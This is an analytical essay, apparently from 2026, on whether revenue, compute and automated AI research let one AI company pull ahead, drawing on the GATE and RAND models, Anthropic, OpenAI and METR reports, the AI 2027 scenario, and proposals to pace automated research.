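The most detailed model of the whole loop is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). In GATE, investment buys chips and research, the resulting compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise people's consumption, so the model has no rival firms and can't show whether one would pull ahead of the others.

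*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models a leader and a follower, which are economic blocs rather than companies. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, after which the initial advantage fades and the feedback loops take over. In about half of 4,000 simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. With a three-month head start, this happened in 39% to 46% of cases, depending on how quickly capital moved.

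Sytsma drew the inputs evenly from wide ranges, so these percentages aren't forecasts. About five in eight simulations assumed that a technological lead would widen by itself, as it might if AI improved its own successors. Those simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 simulations without that assumption, only 82 produced an extreme gap, and in 80 of those the loop came from spending extra income on hardware. So in these simulations, reinvestment rarely entrenched a leader without self-improving AI.

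Sytsma's input ranges help explain why. An income gap adds to the hardware gap each year, while the follower gradually closes the part that already exists. If a 1% income advantage persisted, the hardware advantage would settle between about 0.01% and 1%. Even the top of that range only matches the table above, which assumes that 1% more revenue buys 1% more compute. A company could spend a larger share of its income on chips than a country would, but several things would still slow it.

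### Rivals and the price of an hour's work

Suppose an agent costs $2 an hour to run and replaces a person who costs $100 an hour. Without a rival, the leader might charge $50 an hour. A million copies working around the clock for three months would then bring in about $110 billion. If a rival launched a close substitute and both firms had spare chips, they would undercut each other. At $4 an hour, the same work would bring in about $9 billion.

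Davidson describes the same effect in trade with German manufacturers. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, but if several sellers competed, the manufacturers might keep most of the gains.

Faster progress weakens this brake. When the follower launches, its agent is as good as the leader's was three months earlier. If AI improves slowly, many customers will accept that agent at a lower price. If it improves very quickly, the leader's new agent may do jobs that the follower's can't, and the leader can keep charging close to the wage. To stay in that position, the leader has to keep releasing better agents, because each generation has only about three months without competition.

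### Chips, power and buildings

Prices won't fall all the way to cost if every chip is busy. The leader would then need to get more chips. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres, so a new factory or data centre funded by the first month of sales would take more than a year to build. Until then, the leader would have to outbid others for capacity that already existed or was about to arrive.

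If suppliers will deliver a million chips in a quarter and the two firms have already ordered 400,000 each, a leader that spends twice as much as the follower on the remaining 200,000 gets two-thirds of them. It then has 533,000 chips to the follower's 467,000, or 14% more. Its extra spending also raises the price of the uncommitted chips, and Anthropic already paid a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026.

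GATE includes an adjustment cost that makes compute more expensive the faster the economy tries to add it. The faster the takeoff, the more this cost limits growth in compute. A one-year takeoff would end before any data centre funded by the new revenue opened, so the chips each firm had at the start would matter far more than its sales during the takeoff.

A firm can use better software without waiting for construction. Shulman notes that a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards, while better software can run at once on all the chips a firm has. In GATE's equations, too, investment adds new chips to the stock, while a software improvement multiplies the value of the whole stock. A faster takeoff would therefore make a lead depend more on research and less on revenue, and a firm might earn more in the long run by using its best agents internally than by selling them.

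Davidson also considers whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world combined. The hardest step would be physical construction. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by using impressive demonstrations to attract enough investment to buy most of the world's compute. It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion of factories and robots, it would have to double them every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion before a rival caught up. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he expected a doubling to take about a year just after AGI. He now considers it more plausible if AI research speeds up a great deal first, but still unlikely.

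### Customers who take their time

Shulman gives a reason why good AI agents might bring in little revenue at first. A self-driving car with ten times a human's accident rate saves the driver's wage, but insuring it could cost more than that. Similarly, checking an agent's work might take a company longer than doing the work. Sales would stay low until the agent became reliable enough, then rise quickly.

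Price also affects which jobs companies automate. A technical note from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving uses the rule that automation pays when a machine does a task more cheaply than a person. If a chip shortage pushed the price of an agent to $40 an hour, a company would have no reason to replace workers who cost $25 an hour. The first sales would therefore be concentrated in well-paid work and in rich countries.

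Companies also need time to test an agent, connect it to their systems and have lawyers review the contract. If that takes six months and the follower is three months behind the leader, the follower's agent goes on sale while many customers are still testing the leader's. They can then compare the two or use one offer to negotiate a lower price for the other.

A faster takeoff would shorten some of these delays, because a more capable agent needs less supervision and could do much of the connecting itself. Legal review and staff negotiations would probably speed up much less, so customers would be further behind the frontier than they are now, and more of the leader's advantage would go unsold.

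### Money for followers

An agent that can replace skilled workers would also help the next company to launch one, because investors would expect similar profits from a follower only three months behind. Suppose the leader has $178 billion of revenue and the follower has $100 billion, and each raises another $300 billion. The leader's share of their combined budget then falls from 64% to 54%. Suppliers would probably help fund the follower too, as they have already invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

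With growth of 100 times a year, the leader would have $316 billion to the follower's $100 billion. If each firm also raised the same $300 billion in outside money, the leader's share of their combined budget would fall from 76% to 61%. Outside money therefore narrows the gap at either speed, but followers need more of it when growth is faster, and a large funding round takes months to arrange.

Investors' beliefs could matter more than how quickly they can invest. In the GATE model, uncertainty about how much compute full automation will need tends to reduce and delay investment. Real investors who doubted that a takeoff was under way might hesitate to fund any developer, which would favour the one with sales. Once convinced of the takeoff, they could still stop funding followers if they all believed the leader would win, as they could in a slower market. Followers' funding is safest when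 investors expect large profits but are unsure who will earn them.

### What measured revenue shows

The leading firms' revenue growth sped up each year until the summer of 2026. You and Bye calculate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew in the first eight months of 2026 at a pace that would multiply it by 7.5 in a year. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation to take much longer than many others do, said in an Epoch AI discussion that the leading labs' revenue had grown faster than he had predicted in 2023.

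Growth then stopped accelerating, at least for a while. Combined quarterly revenue rose 76% in the second quarter and 48% in the third, equivalent to growing about 9.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year. At those rates, a company exactly three months ahead would have 1.76 times its follower's revenue in the second quarter and 1.48 times in the third. A slowdown within the year had already been noticed by You and Bye. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first three months, then took about four months to double again. OpenAI's run rate stayed flat in October and November.

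Anthropic's actual lead can also be measured in months. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was about what Anthropic had been earning two months earlier, assuming Anthropic grew steadily between quarters. In the third quarter the lead lengthened to about three and a half months, but Anthropic's revenue stayed at about 1.7 times OpenAI's because growth had slowed. If OpenAI's sales through partners count in full, the lead was shorter, rising from about three weeks to a month and a half.

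You and Bye offer two explanations for the growth in 2026. Coding agents may have caused a single burst of adoption that will level off, as ChatGPT's did, or they may be one in a series of advances that each open a new market. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but they think each further year of such growth would be evidence that AI differs from earlier technologies.

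The amount of paid work that agents do is harder to measure. If all $105 billion of run-rate revenue came from agents that cost a tenth of the wages they replaced, they would do work worth about $1 trillion, or 2% of the world's wage bill. At that price the true share must be lower, because much of the revenue comes from chat subscriptions and agents do many jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do, but it could be higher if agents cost much less than a tenth of the wage.

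In direct tests from autumn 2025, AI did much better on separate tasks than on whole projects. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts judged the best model's work on well-defined professional tasks to be at least as good as a professional's almost half the time. In the Remote Labor Index, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of whole freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so both figures are probably out of date. The gap between them still shows why an AI that succeeds at tasks may not earn a worker's whole wage.

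### Signs that the loop had taken hold

The clearest sign of entrenchment would be a revenue ratio, measured on the same accounting basis, that rose for several quarters even when a rival released a strong model. Faster industry-wide growth would not be enough, because a leader's ratio can rise when growth speeds up and fall back when it slows. Anthropic's revenue lead did not meet that standard in the third quarter.

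A second sign would be that the price of a task stayed close to a worker's wage even after a rival's agent could also do it. In 2026, however, both OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices.

If revenue is giving the leader a compute advantage, its share of newly installed chips should rise, with customers rather than investors paying for them. A larger compute budget is weaker evidence, because the extra spending may only have raised chip prices. Anthropic could come closest to meeting this test, since its customers covered its compute costs in the first half of 2026. But the capacity it has ordered will take years to arrive, and its rivals have ordered a great deal too.

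If agents were replacing skilled workers on a large scale, companies would also pay for them out of salary budgets and plan fewer hires in the jobs agents had taken over. Sales would spread well beyond programming. These changes would show that AI labour was a large business, but not that one firm was pulling away, because several sellers could be sharing the market.

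## Automated research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that sells AI labour pays for its next data centre with revenue from customers. If its agents could do AI research, it could have them work on its next model instead of selling their labour, and it might need customers less. Each better model would do better research and so produce a better successor.

AI developers call it "closing the loop" when AI systems do AI research with little human help. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that closing the loop is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

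### What the companies report

The fullest account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code appeared in early 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code without accounting for their quality.

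Anthropic's tests of research skill are more informative. In one, Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In another experiment, groups of Claude agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

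Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and had its models propose a next step for each. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

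In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). That estimate, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, was below 1% in February. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, puts the company at a similar stage. OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take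 a person four to eight hours, and OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning.

Google's best-known example, from May 2025, shows that a large gain on one step can have little effect overall. Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve agent had made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

### What outsiders have measured

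METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tested such claims. In early 2025 it randomly assigned experienced programmers to work with or without AI, and AI made them 19% slower. In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up in which AI made returning participants 18% faster and new ones 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers kept tasks out of the experiment that they would no longer do without AI.

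Self-reports are even less reliable. METR (2026) says that people in the earlier trial overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. The median respondent in Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, but the company expects the true figure to be lower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its wording, and its counting of one missing answer as a "no".

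METR then got much better access, and for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 a small team studied Anthropic's internal results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI help alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its previous level.

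The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. This may be because Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with its competitors, which would make its own progress look unusually fast. Many of the tests have clear right answers, so they are weaker evidence about open-ended research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

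Outside readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could copy some of what makes its research faster.

Anthropic and METR also disagree about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research by the summer. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed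 the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

There is less outside evidence on OpenAI. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and used AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

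### Cheap labour and scarce experiments

Research needs labour (the thinking and coding that people or agents do) and compute to run experiments. Agents make the labour cheap, but if labour can't replace experiments, thousands of extra agents would wait for the same chips.

Kwa (2026), giving a personal view that some METR colleagues dispute, estimates how much more research each Anthropic researcher produces, given the company's eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the rest, each now produces about √8, or 2.8, times as much. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, because AI probably helps less with the most important code. The figure falls to roughly 2 if AI also writes about 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, as a sketchy estimate from METR's early trial suggests.

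The effect on total research output is smaller. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which research output is labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, 2.8 times as much labour gives 1.77 times as much research. That is close to the 1.8 implied by METR's later study, although METR measured progress on benchmarks rather than research output. According to Infobae, Anthropic's prospectus has since reported that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. By the same method, that would mean about 2.9 times as much research, at the very top of METR's range, so lines of code have probably become a poor measure of research output.

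In Greenblatt's formula, labour can replace compute without limit, though less and less effectively, while other formulas have a ceiling. The table shows research output as labour grows and compute stays fixed. In the first two rows, both inputs are equally important at the start.

| How well labour replaces compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
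| Poorly (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 1.8 times the research | 2.0 | 2 |
| Fairly well (0.83) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| Greenblatt's formula (1) | 3.5 | 12.6 | No limit |

Economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Counting all research compute, they got about 2.6, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate dropped to about zero, which would mean that adding labour without more compute achieves almost nothing. The data covers only four firms and a decade in which AI did little of the research, so it is too limited to show which assumption is right.

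Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that compute would limit automated research. They think AI progress depends heavily on learning from experiments, which better reasoning can't fully replace. Tom Davidson expects compute to become a bottleneck much later, after research has become many times faster. Better researchers could choose more promising experiments, stop bad ones early, avoid bugs and learn more from small models. They would also make algorithms more efficient, so each experiment would need fewer chips.

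METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating over the next year. But a 1.8-fold speedup is consistent with both ends of the table, because ten times the labour would produce it if labour were a poor substitute for compute, and about three times the labour would produce it under Greenblatt's formula. A speedup well above twofold from AI help alone would rule out the first row.

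In 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced code faster than people could review it, and staff had far more ideas than the company could pursue. Claude now reviews every proposed code change, and Anthropic estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more compute than in 2025.

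If compute is the limit, automated research would favour the company with the most chips, and the revenue loop would remain as important. If labour can replace compute, a small lead in models could grow without more chips. Faster research, like faster revenue growth, would also mean that each month of delay sets a rival back further.

### Using compute for research or selling it

A chip that runs an agent for a customer can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI says its median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day in August, at customer prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher. OpenAI's own cost is lower, but if its chips are fully used, the list price is roughly the revenue it gives up by not selling that output.

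In this example with invented numbers, a leader has 100 units of compute and wants to maximize its research progress over two periods. In the first period, each unit it uses for research produces 1 point of progress. That progress improves its research agents, so in the second period each unit produces 1 point plus 0.01 for every point from the first. The leader puts all its compute into research in the second period.

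If it withholds its best model and sells nothing, it makes 100 points in the first period. Each unit then produces 2 points, so it makes 200 more, for a total of 300. If it sells half its compute to customers, it makes only 50 points at first, and each unit later produces 1.5 points. The outcome then depends on how much new compute the revenue buys in time:

| | First period | Compute in second period | Second period | Total |
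|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Sell half, revenue buys 20 units | 50 | 120 | 180 | 230 |
| Sell half, revenue buys 100 units | 50 | 200 | 300 | 350 |

Withholding is better in the first comparison because new chips are scarce or arrive too late. In the second, customers pay for the next cluster, so selling is better. The two are equal when the revenue buys 67 units, about 1.3 for each unit sold.

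At 2026 prices, selling would easily pass that test if chips arrived immediately. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about twice its compute costs. If 40% to 60% of that compute served customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in roughly $3.50 to $5, before staff and other costs. But delivery takes time, and if research could double in speed within months, data centres paid for by the new revenue would open too late to matter much.

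Outside capital also changes the choice. Suppose investors would give the leader another 150 units for the second period whether or not it sold anything. Withholding would then produce 600 points, and selling would produce 575 even if revenue buys 100 units. Extra compute is worth more to the company with the better research agents, so a leader with rich backers has more reason to keep its compute.

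The example leaves out rivals. Customers the leader turns away may go to a competitor and pay for its next cluster. But a competitor can't train on the output of a model the leader doesn't sell.

OpenAI gave more priority to customers in early 2026. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) quotes a former employee who feared that competitors could get ahead. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, agreed with the shift because she thinks the habits of hundreds of millions of users protect the company better than its research does. OpenAI's sales later that year rose and fell with each new model, which gives her view limited support.

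### Mythos and other restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but, citing cybersecurity concerns, said it did not plan to release the model publicly. Mythos Preview led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, according to R&D World. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations to find flaws in important software, and within weeks they had found more than ten thousand serious ones.

Anthropic's staff already had access to Mythos Preview, since the March poll covered their work with it. So for a time, Anthropic did research with a stronger model than its customers could buy. It could afford this because sales of its other models more than doubled its revenue that quarter.

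R&D World suspects that a shortage of compute also influenced the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their subscriptions with outside agent tools, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explained that the company had to manage its capacity. In March, OpenAI had closed its video generator, Sora, which reportedly cost about $1 million a day to run and had earned $2.1 million in total. OpenAI wanted the chips for coding, business customers and an unreleased model.

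Both companies were cutting the uses that earned least per chip, but they kept their main products. A company that expected to win through internal use alone might have given those up to make room for research.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is the most detailed scenario in which the leading AI company keeps its best models for itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. That company, the fictional OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds agents mainly to speed up its own research.

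By early 2026 these agents make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without them. Progress is twice as fast later that year, and three times as fast in January 2027 with a new model, Agent-2. OpenBrain judges Agent-2 too dangerous to release and uses it internally, while selling smaller and cheaper models. In March, 200,000 copies of the next model do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times their speed. Research still runs only about four times as fast, because compute and other steps limit it. By September, with a model that surpasses any human researcher, it runs about 50 times as fast.

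The scenario needs a great deal of compute. OpenBrain has about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025, when OpenAI actually had about 1.9. The accompanying forecast projects that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, with the leading company holding 15% to 20% of it. OpenBrain pays for its share with revenue and investment. A companion analysis by the forecasting firm FutureSearch examined how the leader might reach $100 billion of annual revenue by mid-2027. That looks reasonable, since Anthropic's revenue run rate was already about $65 billion in July 2026. OpenBrain therefore withholds its best model without giving up customers, much as Anthropic did with Mythos.

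The dates looked too early for a while. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they had already moved their own forecasts for full automation of coding to later years. After METR's assessment, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put research acceleration several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for closing the loop.)

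That judgement depends on which of METR's figures one uses. The scenario counts only algorithmic progress, which it assumes is about half of all progress; the rest comes from more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, a 1.8-fold overall speedup means algorithmic progress is running 2.6 times as fast. That is above the scenario's rate for the end of 2026 and a little below its rate for January 2027. METR's lower figure, which includes other companies' models, gives about 1.6, which would put the scenario slightly ahead of reality.

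The assumption of a single leader has fared worst. The leading developers are still close together, although both Anthropic and OpenAI have been using agents heavily in their research. If automated research already had a loop gain well above 1, one of them should be pulling away.

### Talent, data and money after automation

Automation could make the best researchers more valuable at first and less valuable later. While agents write the code and people choose the experiments, each researcher can direct far more work, which gives rivals reason to pay more for those with good judgement. Anthropic regards judgement as people's remaining advantage but suspects that models will acquire it too.

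If AI systems replace human researchers, the talent loop, in which a company's lead attracts researchers who extend it, would become much weaker. A company could run more copies of its best research model instead of hiring, so a reputation that attracts people would bring it little. This could still help whoever is ahead at the time. Researchers who leave take knowledge to competitors, as they did throughout the hiring contests of 2025 and 2026, and a leader that relied on models instead might keep more of what it learns.

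User data would probably matter less too. Research agents produce their own training material, because the company can check the result of every experiment they run, and the staff who correct them provide expert feedback without any privacy problem. A company that wants to sell products would still learn from customers what to build, but chatbot users' ratings would be of little use to a leader that put most of its compute into research.

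Companies would still have to pay for compute, even if customers provided a smaller share of the money. Anthropic expects the pace of fully automated research to depend on the availability of compute and any gains in efficiency. Agents that can do valuable research also make each chip worth more, which should push up its price. Clark links to an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute might become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. Companies with long contracts or their own chips would gain most from that, and newcomers would find it much harder to start.

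### Waiting before a stronger model helps build the next

Some people inside these companies want to slow the loop down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Clark describes a July statement in which more than a thousand employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

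Suppose the leader finishes such a model in January and a rival finishes an equal one in April. If each must wait 90 days before using its model for research, the leader can start in April and the rival in July. The leader stays three months ahead, but the new model can't widen the gap during the wait. If the leader may sell the model in the meantime, it earns revenue, and rivals can learn from the model's answers. A waiting period would therefore shift some of the leader's advantage from automated research back to the revenue loop, where more of it spreads to others.

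IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests that if automated research passed a threshold of serious risk, policy should encourage companies to move compute and staff from that work to serving customers, developing new applications, or doing research that makes automation safer.

A company that waited alone would bear the whole loss. Anthropic says that a pause by one developer would mainly change who leads, and that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't adopt most of its pacing proposals unless the whole industry does.

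OpenAI's experience suggests that a wait that applied only to the strongest model would slow research less than its length implies. In August the company tightened security around its Astra model, and compute for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.
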